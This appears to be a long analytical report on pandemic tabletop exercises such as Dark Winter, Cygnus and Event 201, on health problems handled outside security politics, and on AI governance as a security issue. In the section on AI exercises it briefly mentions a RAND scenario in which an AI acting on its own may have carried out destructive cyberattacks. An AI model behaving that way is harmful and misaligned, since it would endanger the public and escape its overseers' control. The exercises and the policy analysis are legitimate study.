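The designers of an exercise usually begin with the problems they want the players to face. They invent an outbreak that raises those problems, set how fast it spreads and how much vaccine exists, and release the news in stages so that the players have to keep making decisions. Afterwards everyone discusses what went wrong, and the designers write up the lessons.

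Four American organisations, including a Johns Hopkins University centre for biodefence and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, ran the Dark Winter exercise at Andrews Air Force Base near Washington on 22–23 June 2001. Twelve prominent people played the National Security Council, with former senator Sam Nunn as president. The script, Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense's *Dark Winter* (2001), shows that staff steered the discussion by acting as deputies who gave briefings and policy options, handing individual players memos about their own departments, and screening mock television news.

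On the first simulated day, the players learned of 20 confirmed cases of smallpox in Oklahoma City. The country had 12 million doses of vaccine. Six days later there were 2,000 cases in 15 states. A week after that there were 16,000 cases and 1,000 deaths, and the vaccine had run out. A final slide projected 3 million cases and a million deaths by early February.

The council had met to discuss Iraqi troops near Kuwait, so the players were thinking about war before they heard of any patients. Later, a memo called an Iraqi defector's claim that Iraq was behind the attack "highly credible", though there was no forensic evidence. The deputies recommended compulsory isolation of patients, federal travel restrictions and penalties for spreading dangerous information. The designers also included some of the harms of such measures. Another memo told the attorney general of credible allegations of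 illegal detention, and of reports that the authorities were isolating poor people and people of colour more often than others.

In the late 1990s, many security officials still doubted that a large biological attack was likely. Lakoff's *Unprepared* describes Dark Winter as an attempt to change their minds. The designers chose players whose views other officials would trust, and made a video later shown to members of Congress. John Hamre, the think tank's director, testified that the players had expected to discuss the machinery of government and ended up asking "how do we save democracy in America?"

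### Where the 3 million cases came from

The projection depends on two numbers, the 3,000 people infected in the first attack and the ten people whom each case goes on to infect:

cases in a later generation = first infections × (people infected by each case)ⁿ

Here n is the number of further generations. After three generations, 3,000 × 10 × 10 × 10 gives 3 million cases. If each case infects three people instead of ten, 3,000 × 3 × 3 × 3 gives 81,000, which is still a national disaster but 37 times smaller. The script's notes describe the slide's numbers as "highly speculative".

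Real outbreaks were mostly much smaller. *Transmission patterns of smallpox* (Bhatnagar, Stoto and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 51 outbreaks in Europe and North America after 1945. The first case infected a median of two people, and three or fewer in over two-thirds of the outbreaks, but the number ranged from none to 38. In hospital outbreaks where doctors failed to recognise the first case, the median was 15.

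Ten is therefore a defensible figure for the first round of spread, when nobody is looking for smallpox, but much harder to defend for later rounds, when doctors have recognized the disease and are isolating patients. The designers could reply that few Americans in 2001 had much immunity left, since routine vaccination had stopped in 1972.

According to Lakoff, the designers looked at 34 European outbreaks and took their transmission rate from one in Yugoslavia in 1972 because it would produce a cascading crisis, not because it was the most likely rate. *Dark Winter and the Spring of 1972* (Barrett, 2006) describes how a pilgrim returning to Kosovo infected about 11 people. The next generation had 142 cases, or roughly 13 for each earlier one, but only about 20 more people caught the disease after that, bringing the total to 174. Yugoslavia had received vaccine and medical workers from abroad,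 and it vaccinated the entire country.

Barrett thinks that without this help the epidemic might well have continued as in Dark Winter. The vaccine shortage therefore mattered as much as the rate of spread, and the designers had built both into the exercise. Lakoff concludes that no decision open to the players could have averted the disaster.

Barrett's main complaint is that the designers left out the history of the outbreak in Kosovo, which had 5 per cent of Yugoslavia's population but 71 per cent of the cases. Kosovo's Albanian majority had few clinics and little trust in the government, which sent soldiers to vaccinate them. Most of the soldiers spoke no Albanian. People would not name their contacts, so the first attempt at containment failed. The exercise taught players mainly that they needed more vaccine. Including this history might have taught them to build clinics and earn trust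 before an attack.

*Modeling potential responses to smallpox as a bioterrorist weapon* (Meltzer, Damon and colleagues, 2001), a study led by CDC scientists, used more modest assumptions and reached a different conclusion in the same year. The researchers assumed 100 initial infections, with each case infecting three other people. They found that isolating a quarter of infectious patients each day, along with enough vaccination to cut transmission by a third, could stop the outbreak after about 4,200 cases. They judged a stockpile of 40 million doses adequate. They also found that the rate of spread mattered more than any other number in the model, since doubling it multiplied the cases over a year more than a hundredfold.

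### The vaccine and the volunteers

Dark Winter probably made the US purchase of smallpox vaccine faster and larger but did not start it. The exercise script mentions an existing CDC contract for 40 million doses. Pitt Med, the University of Pittsburgh's medical magazine, reports that the designers briefed Vice President Dick Cheney on the exercise in September 2001, that the government ordered new vaccine within the week, and that the country later had 300 million doses. The university had recently hired the designers, so the magazine had some reason to flatter them. The anthrax mailings that killed five Americans in October and November 2001 would also have alarmed the government even without the exercise.

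Dark Winter's influence on the smallpox vaccination programme is less clear. In December 2002, President Bush announced that the government would offer the vaccine to health workers who might have to respond to an attack. The goal was to vaccinate about 500,000 people in 30 days, and up to 10 million in a second phase. Barrett credits the Dark Winter briefings with winning support for a national campaign, and Cheney reportedly wanted to vaccinate widely. However, D. A. Henderson, who had founded the Johns Hopkins centre, opposed widespread vaccination because of the vaccine's side effects.

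Other causes are easier to document. The Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005) describes the fears that followed the 2001 attacks and press reports that Iraq might have the virus. It adds that the government did not share its intelligence with the people it was asking to take the vaccine. Official advisers first suggested vaccinating up to 20,000 people. The Congressional Research Service's *Smallpox Vaccine Stockpile and Vaccination Policy* gives a practical reason why the number rose to 500,000. The first plan relied on a few designated hospitals, but health officials and hospital administrators pointed out that patients would go to the nearest hospital, so every hospital would need a vaccinated team.

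Fewer than 40,000 civilians volunteered for the smallpox vaccine. Some hospitals refused to take part, partly because recently vaccinated staff could infect vulnerable patients with the live virus in the vaccine. According to the Institute of Medicine, weekly vaccinations fell from several thousand to a few hundred after doctors reported cases of heart inflammation in March 2003, and only five people were vaccinated in August 2004. Congress did not set up compensation for injured volunteers until three months after vaccination began.

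The senior officials accepted the threat, but most of the nurses and doctors who would have borne the risk did not act on it. Securitization theory tends to treat the audience as whoever can authorise emergency measures. This measure also needed volunteers, who had not attended the exercise at Andrews and wanted to know how likely an attack was.

The preparations both hurt and helped other public health work. Barrett cites a survey of 539 local health agencies in which 53 per cent said preparing for bioterrorism had taken significant resources from work such as prenatal care and school immunisation. But government money for smallpox defence paid for a safer vaccine, which became the main one against mpox, a related disease, in 2022, although most of the American stock had expired by then.

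### From Atlantic Storm to Crimson Contagion

The Dark Winter team ran Atlantic Storm on 14 January 2005 with a Johns Hopkins centre and a network of European and American biosecurity experts. The team's centre, now called the Center for Health Security, describes the exercise as a mock summit of transatlantic leaders responding to a bioterrorist attack. Former officials played presidents and prime ministers, who had to decide whether to share smallpox vaccine. Relias Media's *Bioterror game finds nations reticent to share smallpox vaccine post-attack* reports that the players were surprised by how unequal the stocks were. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands could vaccinate their whole populations, while Italy and Sweden had enough for about a tenth of theirs.

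This lesson supported international cooperation, and COVID-19 later showed how much it was needed. The attack in the scenario was less believable. In it, a splinter group of al-Qaida released smallpox as a dry powder, but American forces in Afghanistan had found no sign that al-Qaida could grow viruses.

The centre, which had returned to Johns Hopkins, held Clade X in Washington on 15 May 2018. In the scenario, a group that wanted to reduce the world's population released an engineered virus that killed 150 million people. The players again played advisers to an American president. The organisers recommended developing vaccines in months instead of years, strengthening public health at home and abroad, and overseeing dangerous research more closely.

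The US health department ran Crimson Contagion between January and August 2019. It was a functional exercise, in which officials from twelve states and many federal agencies practised their actual jobs. In the scenario, travellers from China brought an influenza virus to Chicago, and the planners projected 110 million illnesses and 586,000 deaths in the United States. The draft report described confusion over which agency was in charge, too little money, and shortages of masks and other supplies that the country mostly imported. Officials had marked the report as not for disclosure, but *The New York Times* published it in March 2020, when American hospitals were running short of masks.

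### Cygnus and the cost of secrecy

Public Health England, then the national health protection agency, ran Exercise Cygnus for the British government in October 2016. Over three days, about 950 people from ministries, the health service, prisons and local emergency bodies worked through the seventh week of a simulated severe influenza pandemic. Ministers held mock meetings of the government's emergency committee. The exercise's report concluded that Britain's plans and capacity were insufficient for the extreme demands of a severe pandemic. It raised particular doubts about whether social care could cope if hospitals discharged many patients.

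The government did not publish the report. After the press drew attention to it in March 2020, Moosa Qureshi, a hospital doctor, began legal action to obtain it. The health department argued that disclosure would interfere with policy-making. *The Guardian* published a leaked copy in May, and the department released the report in October, after the information regulator intervened.

There is a reasonable case for some confidentiality, since officials may speak less frankly if they expect their admissions to become public, and a hostile state could use a list of weaknesses. But care home managers could have used the main finding on social care, which was of no obvious use to an enemy. The delay also made the government look as if it were hiding a warning it had ignored.

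The British government had acted on part of the warning, but only eight of the report's 22 recommendations were complete when COVID-19 arrived, partly because officials had moved to preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. Work was well advanced on a draft law giving ministers extra powers in a pandemic, which became the basis of the Coronavirus Act 2020. The exercise therefore did more to prepare emergency powers than to prepare care homes. This needn't reflect a preference for coercion, since fixing social care takes far more money than drafting a bill.

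Cygnus also shows that a scenario can mislead without exaggerating. The exercise began in week seven of the simulated pandemic, so participants did not have to consider stopping the disease early by testing and tracing contacts. It also involved influenza, which fitted Britain's existing plans. The official COVID-19 inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. In February 2016, participants in a smaller exercise, Alice, had discussed quarantine and contact tracing for a simulated outbreak of MERS, a disease caused by a coronavirus. The government did not release the report on Alice until 2021.

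### Event 201 and the people who thought it was a plan

On 18 October 2019, the Johns Hopkins centre, the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation held Event 201 in New York. In the scenario, a new coronavirus spread from bats to pigs to people in Brazil and killed 65 million people in 18 months. The fifteen players came from business, government and public health, and included the head of China's disease control agency. They sat as an international advisory board, whereas the players in Dark Winter had sat as one country's security council. The organisers called for governments and companies to cooperate on medical supplies, keep travel and trade going, and counter false information.

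Within weeks of the first reports from Wuhan, people online claimed that Event 201 had predicted COVID-19 or had been a rehearsal for a deliberate release. The centre replied in January 2020 that it had made no prediction and that the numbers in its model did not describe the new virus. The claims spread anyway, and the second *Plandemic* film brought them to a large audience that August.

The coincidence is less surprising than it looks, because coronaviruses had already caused SARS in 2002 and MERS in 2012, which gave anyone designing a realistic exercise good reason to choose one. In March 2021, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, ran an exercise about a fictional mpox attack set in May 2022. A real mpox outbreak came to light that month, and similar accusations followed.

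Disclaimers seem to do little to prevent conspiracy theories about the exercises. *The 2001 Dark Winter Tabletop Exercise*, a post in an online discussion group, calls Dark Winter a rehearsal for Event 201 and for a "pseudo-pandemic", even though it reproduces a notice that the scenario and the modelling inputs were fictional. Openness does not prevent such theories either. The organisers streamed Event 201 live, and the theorists took their material from the recordings. No one knows how many people refused a vaccine or ignored health advice because of Event 201, and many of them probably already distrusted Bill Gates or the government.

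### Do exercises improve the response?

Designers usually answer criticism of their assumptions by saying that they are not making forecasts. O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby (2002) wrote in *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* that they built the exercise to examine the challenges senior policymakers would face in an attack. An outbreak the players could easily contain would have revealed few gaps. Barrett, though critical, accepts that a worst case makes sense for this purpose.

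The reply works for some lessons but not others. During Dark Winter, the players argued about whether the president or the governors controlled the National Guard. That confusion would matter whether each case infected three people or ten. But how many doses to buy, and how much to take from other health programmes to pay for them, depends on how likely the attack is and how fast the disease spreads, neither of which exercises measure. *Crisis! How emergency preparedness logic changes global health policy*, an essay on Lakoff's book, makes the related point that preparedness scenarios often use sophisticated models but rely on assumptions with little basis in measurement.

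Evidence that exercises improve real responses is thin, because most studies ask participants what they thought. In *Influenza outbreak management tabletop exercise for congregate living settings*, staff of shared care homes and similar places felt readier to manage an outbreak afterwards, but the researchers did not check whether they acted differently. Participants in *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*, which covers Asia, the Middle East and Africa, valued the contacts they made with other sectors and countries. This benefit is plausible, and quite useful if it means that health officials know whom to call. *PanStop* describes a 2017 exercise in Fiji that brought the agriculture and transport ministries together with the health ministry, at the health ministry's request.

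The best example of a practical benefit comes from South Korea. On 17 December 2019, South Korean disease control officials held a tabletop exercise about a family who returned from China with an unidentified pneumonia. They worked out how to identify an unknown coronavirus and test for it, and Reuters later reported that this helped them develop tests quickly when COVID-19 arrived. The reforms South Korea made to its system after a serious MERS outbreak in 2015 probably helped more. Still, the participants had the laboratories and the authority to use what they learned a few weeks later. Cygnus reached more people, but many of its recommendations needed money or decisions from somebody else.

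### Exercises about AI

Some organisations now run simulation exercises for AI too. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, held two tabletop exercises on AI security incidents with technology companies in 2024, and published a playbook based on them in January 2025. Although a security agency led the work, the playbook is a fairly undramatic guide to sharing information voluntarily, of the kind a health agency might have written about outbreaks.

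RAND, an American research organisation, used a setting much closer to Dark Winter. In its "Day After AGI" exercises, which it described in publications in 2025, players act as senior members of the National Security Council. In one scenario they have to respond to destructive cyberattacks without knowing whether a foreign state, terrorists or an AI acting on its own is responsible. Players in that position will naturally ask whom to blame and how to strike back, and are less likely to ask which safety rules might have prevented the attack.

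The AI Futures Project, a small American forecasting group, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario it published in April 2025. Players in these exercises act as governments, AI companies and AI systems, so security officials share the decisions with company leaders. The scenario assumes that AI systems will soon speed up AI research enormously.

In an AI exercise, the assumed speed of progress affects the players' choices much as the assumed infection rate did in Dark Winter. If AI systems become far more capable within months, the players have no time to pass a law, and an emergency decision by the president looks like the only choice. If the same change takes ten years, legislators can hold hearings and regulators can test systems as they appear. Designers could test how much an exercise's lesson depends on its assumptions by running the scenario at both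 speeds, and once with regulators in place of the security council.

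## Which health problems have been handled without security politics, and at what cost?

Designers of exercises tend to choose sudden epidemics, which are a small part of public health. Governments have handled many other health problems, some far deadlier than Ebola, through budgets, treaties, product standards and routine laboratory work. These cases are evidence against the idea that health framings naturally lead to security politics. However, some of them involved more security politics than their admirers suggest, and diseases that alarm nobody often get very little money.

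### Smallpox during the Cold War

In May 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, asked WHO's members to eradicate smallpox, which may have killed 300 million people in the twentieth century. The Soviet Union had eliminated the disease at home by 1936 but still had hundreds of imported cases a year. WHO set up a programme in 1959 and then neglected it. Manela's *A Pox on Your Narrative* reports that the programme had one medical officer in Geneva, four field staff and at most $200,000 a year. The United States preferred its own campaign against malaria, in which the Soviet Union had no part.

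The US government reversed its position on smallpox eradication in 1965, when the malaria campaign was failing and the Vietnam War was damaging America's reputation in poor countries. WHO began an intensified campaign in 1967, when smallpox was still killing about 2 million people a year, and the last natural case occurred in 1977. The whole effort cost about $98 million. The Soviet Union gave nearly 1.7 billion of the roughly 2 billion doses of vaccine, and the United States gave much of the money. The United States eventually spent $32 million on eradication, about two years' worth of the $15–20 million a year it had been spending to keep smallpox out.

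CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication*, a paper from one of the think tanks behind Dark Winter, gives three reasons why US-Soviet cooperation held: eradication served both countries' interests, WHO provided a forum both could use, and politicians mostly left the health experts alone. Manela adds that WHO could take the credit that neither superpower would have conceded to the other. When some Soviet vaccine proved ineffective, D. A. Henderson, the American who ran the programme, resolved the problem quietly with Soviet officials to avoid embarrassing anyone.

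The programme's daily work was ordinary public health, but Cold War security concerns helped it get funding. One American official defended health aid by saying that "the best breeding place for Communism is disease and poverty".

*The World Health Organization and global smallpox eradication* reports that vaccinators in South Asia sometimes used force, that WHO staff planned these campaigns with politicians, soldiers and police, and that nearly everyone involved later played down the connection. Force was the exception, but Manela describes a team breaking into a tribal leader's home in India at night and vaccinating him after a violent struggle. The programme aimed for zero cases everywhere and could not let any village refuse, so it could resort to force without anyone calling smallpox a threat to the nation.

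Smallpox was also an unusually easy target. It had no animal host, its victims were easy to recognise, and the vaccine survived hot climates. The malaria campaign had more money and similar politics, but mosquitoes became resistant to the insecticide. Although the smallpox campaign succeeded, it did not always meet the most urgent needs of the people it was meant to help. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* describes vaccinators who arrived in Bangladesh during a cholera epidemic and could do nothing about the cholera.

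### The influenza laboratories

WHO's influenza network has lasted much longer. It began in 1952 with laboratories in 25 countries and now covers 127 countries, areas and territories, according to WHO's *70 years of GISRS* (2022). National centres test samples from patients, about 3.4 million a year before COVID-19, and send some 20,000 viruses a year to a few specialised laboratories, which work out how the viruses have changed. Twice a year, experts use the results to recommend strains for the next vaccines, and manufacturers start production.

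The network identified a new influenza virus in Singapore in 1957 and gave laboratories elsewhere the materials to test for it. Early detection did not prevent the pandemic that followed, which killed more than a million people. The network has more consistently helped manufacturers update the vaccine every season against a disease that kills up to 650,000 people a year. The vaccine's protection is far from complete, particularly when experts forecast the wrong strains.

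Routine probably did much to keep the selection of flu vaccine strains out of security politics. The experts who choose the strains meet every February and September, whether or not people are alarmed about flu, and countries have a reason to keep sending viruses because they will want a good vaccine the next year. The meetings have continued through the disputes over the Pandemic Agreement and the American withdrawal from WHO. CIDRAP's *WHO selects viruses for 2027 southern hemisphere flu shots* reports that the experts chose strains for that season in September 2026. Two of those strains came from Missouri and Pennsylvania, where laboratories collected them in 2025, before the withdrawal took effect.

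The exchange broke down over H5N1 bird flu, when Indonesia stopped sending samples. The laboratories and the method were the same as for seasonal influenza, but governments feared a pandemic and expected a vaccine shortage. The benefit-sharing framework of 2011 seems to have helped. In 2020–21, 15 of the 17 countries that reported human cases of animal influenza shared their viruses, and the other two had no material left to share. The framework has not been tested in an influenza pandemic, so it is unclear whether countries would still share viruses when vaccine is short.

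### Tobacco, roads and needles

Tobacco kills more than 7 million people a year by WHO's estimate, a toll that few epidemics have matched. WHO's members responded with a treaty, the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, which they adopted in 2003 and which has 183 parties. The parties commit to taxing tobacco, restricting advertising, putting warnings on packets, protecting people from secondhand smoke, and keeping the industry from influencing health policy. The share of the world's adults who use tobacco fell from about a third in 2000 to about a fifth in 2024.

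The treaty may not account for all of the decline in smoking, which had already begun in many countries. In a 2019 *BMJ* study, Steven Hoffman and colleagues found no significant change in the worldwide trend in cigarette consumption after 2003. Consumption fell faster than expected in rich countries and rose in poorer ones, where the companies were looking for new customers. But smoking has generally fallen more where governments carried out more of the treaty's measures, which suggests that carrying out the measures reduces smoking more than signing the treaty alone.

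Tobacco control has involved plenty of conflict. Philip Morris brought international claims against Uruguay and Australia over their packaging rules, and lost both. These were ordinary legal disputes with published rulings, and that approach suited the problem because smoking kills slowly and cigarettes are legal and familiar. The remedies are also easy to share, because a cigarette tax in Uruguay doesn't stop Brazil from imposing its own.

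Road safety is a similar case. The United States passed a federal vehicle safety law in 1966, and the first head of the new road safety agency was William Haddon, a doctor trained in public health. Haddon wanted officials to spend less time blaming drivers and more time changing cars and roads so that crashes did less damage. US road deaths fell from 5.5 per 100 million miles driven in 1966 to about 1.3 in 2023. The yearly total fell much less, from about 51,000 to 41,000, because Americans were driving more than three times as far.

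Much of the world has not had this success. Road deaths fell only from about 1.25 million in 2010 to 1.19 million in 2021, and about nine in ten were in low- and middle-income countries. The UN aims to halve road deaths by 2030. Handling them as an ordinary policy problem gave rich countries decades to improve their roads and cars, but it has also let other governments treat more than a million deaths a year as normal.

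Harm reduction for people who inject drugs is a less clear-cut example. In Edinburgh in the early 1980s, police pressure made clean needles hard to buy, and people shared needles. By the mid-1980s, about half of the drug injectors tested at one practice there had HIV, compared with about one in twenty of those tested in and around Glasgow. Britain then began to open needle exchanges, and in 1988 the government's advisers argued that HIV was a greater danger than drug misuse. Fear of HIV had made officials more relaxed about drug misuse, which is a hopeful version of what Hansen calls replacement.

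Australia also adopted needle exchanges early. A government-funded evaluation estimated that they prevented about 32,000 HIV infections and 97,000 hepatitis C infections between 2000 and 2009, at a cost of A$243 million. These estimates depend on assumptions about how much people would otherwise have shared needles, but the programme would have been worthwhile even if it had prevented far fewer infections.

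The needle exchanges stayed in ordinary politics largely because health departments ran them locally and claimed only to prevent infections. They did not keep security politics out of drug policy as a whole. President Reagan declared drug trafficking a national security threat in 1986, and in September 2025 the United States began military strikes on boats that it said were carrying drugs. A health programme and a security campaign can evidently address the same problem for decades without one replacing the other.

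### The price of not causing alarm

Non-communicable diseases, such as heart disease, cancer, diabetes and chronic lung disease, cause about three-quarters of the world's deaths. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research centre, estimates that they receive about 2 per cent of international health aid. HIV received nearly a quarter of this aid just before COVID-19, though it caused 1 to 2 per cent of deaths.

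The comparison exaggerates the neglect somewhat. HIV kills fewer people than it used to partly because aid pays for treatment, so a low death toll does not mean the money is wasted. Many people who die of heart disease are old, and aid goes mainly to poor countries, where infections still cause a larger share of deaths than elsewhere. But about 18 million people a year die of non-communicable diseases before the age of 70, over four-fifths of them in low- and middle-income countries. Since drugs for high blood pressure are cheap, a 2 per cent share seems too small.

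It is less clear that the lack of security language explains why chronic disease gets so little aid. Malaria and childhood vaccination get far more, though politicians seldom present either as a security issue. Donors like problems with a simple remedy and a result they can count, such as bed nets or vaccinated children. Treating chronic disease requires clinics that see the same patients for decades. Calling diabetes a threat to the nation would not make it easier to treat, and Wenham's criticism of overusing the security label suggests that audiences would soon stop listening.

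### Can "risk" do what "security" cannot?

Campaigners who want to attract money without inviting emergency powers might call a problem a "risk", and Corry provides the best theoretical case for doing so. Other scholars had argued that the politics of risk was just a new form of security politics, and a more worrying one because it could make exceptional measures permanent and aim them at hypothetical dangers. Corry answers that framing a problem as a risk ("riskification") leads to a different kind of politics because the aim is to change the conditions that make harm possible.

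The minister in the Tarn fever example could have sealed the border to keep out infected travellers. A minister who thought in terms of risk would ask why the fever would spread so easily once it arrived, and might find dirty wells and villages without a nurse. Repairing the wells would take years and would be worth doing even if the fever never came. Risk politics doesn't require an enemy, though Corry accepts that it has dangers of its own.

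Road safety fits this account well, since Haddon's approach was to change the conditions in which people crashed. Pandemic policy fits it less well. In *From security to risk*, McInnes and Roemer-Mahler (2017) argue that the word "risk" has changed its meaning in pandemic policy. Epidemiologists use it for a probability they can estimate from cases, while officials and philanthropists use it for catastrophes whose probability nobody knows. Bill Gates, for instance, has said that "we can't compute the odds" of a pandemic but should prepare anyway. The World Economic Forum's yearly reports had ranked pandemics among the top five global risks by impact, but never among the top five by likelihood.

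When nobody can say how likely a disaster is, the argument for preparing has to rest on the size of the possible loss. A commission on global health risks asked for $4.5 billion a year for preparedness and noted that pandemics could cost more than $6 trillion over the century. McInnes and Roemer-Mahler object that such figures make a proposal almost impossible to oppose. The commission's case is stronger than they allow. Its proposal would cost $450 billion over a century, so preparedness would pay for itself if it prevented 7.5 per cent of the loss. But this calculation doesn't show that pandemic preparedness is the best use of the money, and McInnes and Roemer-Mahler are more convincing on that point. The West African Ebola epidemic killed fewer than 12,000 people, while by their figures diarrhoea kills about 750,000 infants in Africa every year.

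Unlike diarrhoea deaths, Ebola cases kept doubling in 2014, so preventing an epidemic may be worth more than its final death toll suggests. But poor countries have less say than rich ones in choosing which dangers count as global risks, and a neutral-sounding word can make that choice harder to see and dispute. Surveillance and new vaccines can help everyone, but they help least with what already kills people in poor countries.

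McInnes and Roemer-Mahler also compare how three organisations described the danger from Ebola in 2014–15:

- WHO spoke mainly of a medical danger to people in West Africa, and proposed surveillance, treatment and infection control. It also spoke of economic damage and security, which made it easier for other organisations to join in.
- Médecins Sans Frontières spoke almost entirely of patients, the spread of the disease and overwhelmed clinics, and asked for a huge medical deployment.
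- The UN Security Council spoke mainly of security and the danger that fragile states would fail, although its members also mentioned economies, human rights and health.

They conclude that interests and values influence what each organisation calls a risk. This is probably true, but the comparison is weak evidence for it, because a medical charity would talk about patients even if it had no interests to protect. It is more surprising that Médecins Sans Frontières' medical account of the epidemic and the Security Council's security account both led to a request for soldiers.

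McInnes and Roemer-Mahler see no functional difference between being "at risk" and being "under threat", whereas Corry does. Each view seems right for some cases. When officials can count the harm and see what reduces it, as they can with road accidents, talk of risk leads to adjustments that anyone can check. When the harm is a catastrophe that has not happened, talk of risk can lead to stockpiles and emergency procedures, which look much like preparations against a threat. *Politics for the day after tomorrow* goes further and argues that everyday risk management depends on larger security claims to justify it. That may hold for climate change, but seat belts did not need such claims to justify them.

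### What separates the two groups

Five features help explain which health problems become security issues: the problem is unfamiliar, moves fast, crosses borders and endangers rich countries, and remedies are scarce. The table gives rough judgements of how these features apply to some of the cases.

| Problem | Unfamiliar? | Fast? | Crosses borders? | Danger to rich countries? | Scarce remedies? | Political treatment |
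|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola, 2014 | Yes, in West Africa | Yes | Yes | Small, but widely feared | Yes | Security |
| H5N1 bird flu, 2006 | Yes | Potentially | Yes | Yes | Yes | Security |
| Smallpox, 1967 | No | Yes | Yes | Some | No | Mostly ordinary |
| Seasonal influenza | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not in rich countries | Ordinary |
| Tobacco | No | No | Through trade | Yes | No | Ordinary |
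| HIV, 2000 | No | No | Yes | Mostly indirect | Yes, in Africa | Security language, mostly ordinary measures |
| Antimicrobial resistance | No | No | Yes | Yes | Increasingly | Some security language, ordinary measures |

Smallpox and seasonal influenza both spread quickly and cross borders, so these traits explain less than one might expect about which diseases become security issues. Ebola and bird flu differ mainly in that they were unfamiliar and had no remedy that everyone could get. Danger to rich countries is also only a partial explanation, because fear can matter more than exposure. In December 2014 a British nurse flew from London to Glasgow while infected with Ebola. No other passenger caught it, but the health department sent nine reassuring tweets in a day.

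HIV fits the list badly. By the time the Security Council discussed it in 2000, doctors had known about AIDS for almost twenty years, it spread slowly, and patients in rich countries had effective drugs. The list would predict little security talk at that point, but there was a great deal, largely because an American government chose to use such language. The list predicts coercion better. In the 1980s, when the disease was new and untreatable, Cuba confined people with HIV to sanatoriums and the United States barred infected foreigners. Cuba relaxed its policy in the 1990s, though the American ban lasted until 2010.

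Antimicrobial resistance, which makes infections harder to treat as microbes evolve to survive the drugs, directly caused more than a million deaths in 2021. It crosses every border and threatens patients even in the richest hospitals, and companies are developing few new antibiotics. In 2013 England's chief medical officer, Sally Davies, asked the government to put it on the national register of risks alongside terrorism. Governments have responded with action plans, better surveillance and limits on antibiotics in farming. Resistance grows a little each year, so there is no obvious day for a minister to declare an emergency, and this seems to outweigh the reasons for treating it as a security threat.

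Smallpox is the closest thing to a controlled test. In 1967 it was a familiar disease with a plentiful vaccine, and the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against it despite their hostility. By 2001 eradication had made the disease unfamiliar and the vaccine scarce, and the players in the Dark Winter exercise treated an outbreak of the same virus as an act of war. But familiarity and vaccine supply were not the only differences, because in the exercise an enemy might have released the virus on purpose.

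## Is AI already governed as a security issue, and could a health framing change that?

Governments already treat AI partly as a security issue, so a health framing would have to compete with existing laws and habits. The US government restricts exports of AI chips, keeps its tests for the most powerful models classified, and in June 2026 issued an order that led a company to withdraw its two best models. Several American states, however, have passed AI laws that look more like routine regulation.

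### How American institutions talk about AI

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells chose their twenty-five texts from people with enough authority to influence the debate. The texts include executive orders, reports to Congress, scientists' statements, and articles from CNN and *The New York Times*. They marked passages with thirty codes, such as "risk", "regulation" and "adversary", then counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

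The counts suggest two distinct ways of talking. "Regulation" appeared with "risk" 66 times and with "threat" 7 times. "Risk" was about three times as common as "threat" overall, which explains only part of that gap. "Adversary" appeared with "militarization" 18 times and with "regulation" once.

How an institution talked about AI depended largely on its job. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on AI, which advised the president and Congress, militarization made up 10.7 per cent of the codes and regulation 3.3 per cent. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the figures were 1.6 and 20.3 per cent. The commission mentioned China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that rivalry with China and the mandates of defence bodies encourage talk of threats, while civilian departments that already have regulations to use treat the same worries as routine administration.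 They had too few documents to tell whether the president's party explained the difference.

The study shows how officials talk when they discuss AI and security, but not how much of AI policy is about security. The researchers looked for government documents that dealt with national security, technological risks or emerging threats, so they were bound to find a lot of security language.

A policy's language is also a poor guide to the legal powers behind it. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's main example of risk language is President Biden's order, which required developers of the largest models to report on their training and test results. They class this requirement as normal politics because drug companies and airlines have similar duties. But Biden based it on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

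The paper predicts that security framing will have mixed consequences. It could lead states to militarize AI, spend more on the race and take less care. In an extreme case, one country might attack another's data centres to stop it from winning. However, a government that makes companies guard their models against Chinese spies also keeps those models from terrorists, which benefits everyone. The paper favours managing AI as a risk and eventually through ordinary politics, though it admits that constant talk of risk can make insecurity seem permanent.

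### Chips, institutes and an arms race

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, citing their military uses. This was security policy, but the department published the rules and used powers that Congress had granted in 2018. In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to license some of these sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. Officials who thought the chips endangered the nation's survival would be unlikely to have sold permission to export them, so at least this part of the controls looks more like trade policy than emergency defence.

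Britain and the United States both renamed their AI safety institutes in 2025. In February, Britain's became the AI Security Institute, and the government told it to focus on serious harms such as crime and attacks rather than bias or free speech. A speaker in the House of Lords later asked for a broader definition of safety that would include mental health, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026). In June, the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for regulation.

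The new names do not describe the work well. The American centre has neither "safety" nor "security" in its name, but in May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models. Aruba Today's *U.S. to assess new AI models before their release* quotes the centre as aiming to "advance the state of AI security".

Security language can also be a reason to regulate less. According to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*, the White House's 2025 action plan called winning the AI race a national security imperative. The plan also proposed removing rules that slowed companies down. Khlaaf and West, in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that talk of an arms race lets AI companies replace established safety standards with weaker ones of their own. They contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr,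 a nuclear engineer who proposed that nuclear power should be no more dangerous to people than routine living, or about 100 deaths a year per million people. Starr thought experts should measure such risks and democratic institutions should decide which to accept.

Their example also counts against blaming rivalry alone, since American regulators set strict nuclear standards during an actual arms race. But Khlaaf and West have identified that the exceptional measure in an AI race can be an exemption from the usual restrictions, whereas in an epidemic it is usually an extra restriction.

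### The order of 12 June

The White House changed course in the spring of 2026, mainly because of the capabilities of new models. Anthropic's Mythos could find security flaws in software so quickly that the company withheld it from the public. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) describes it as the first model to cause panic, and OpenAI soon had a model that matched it.

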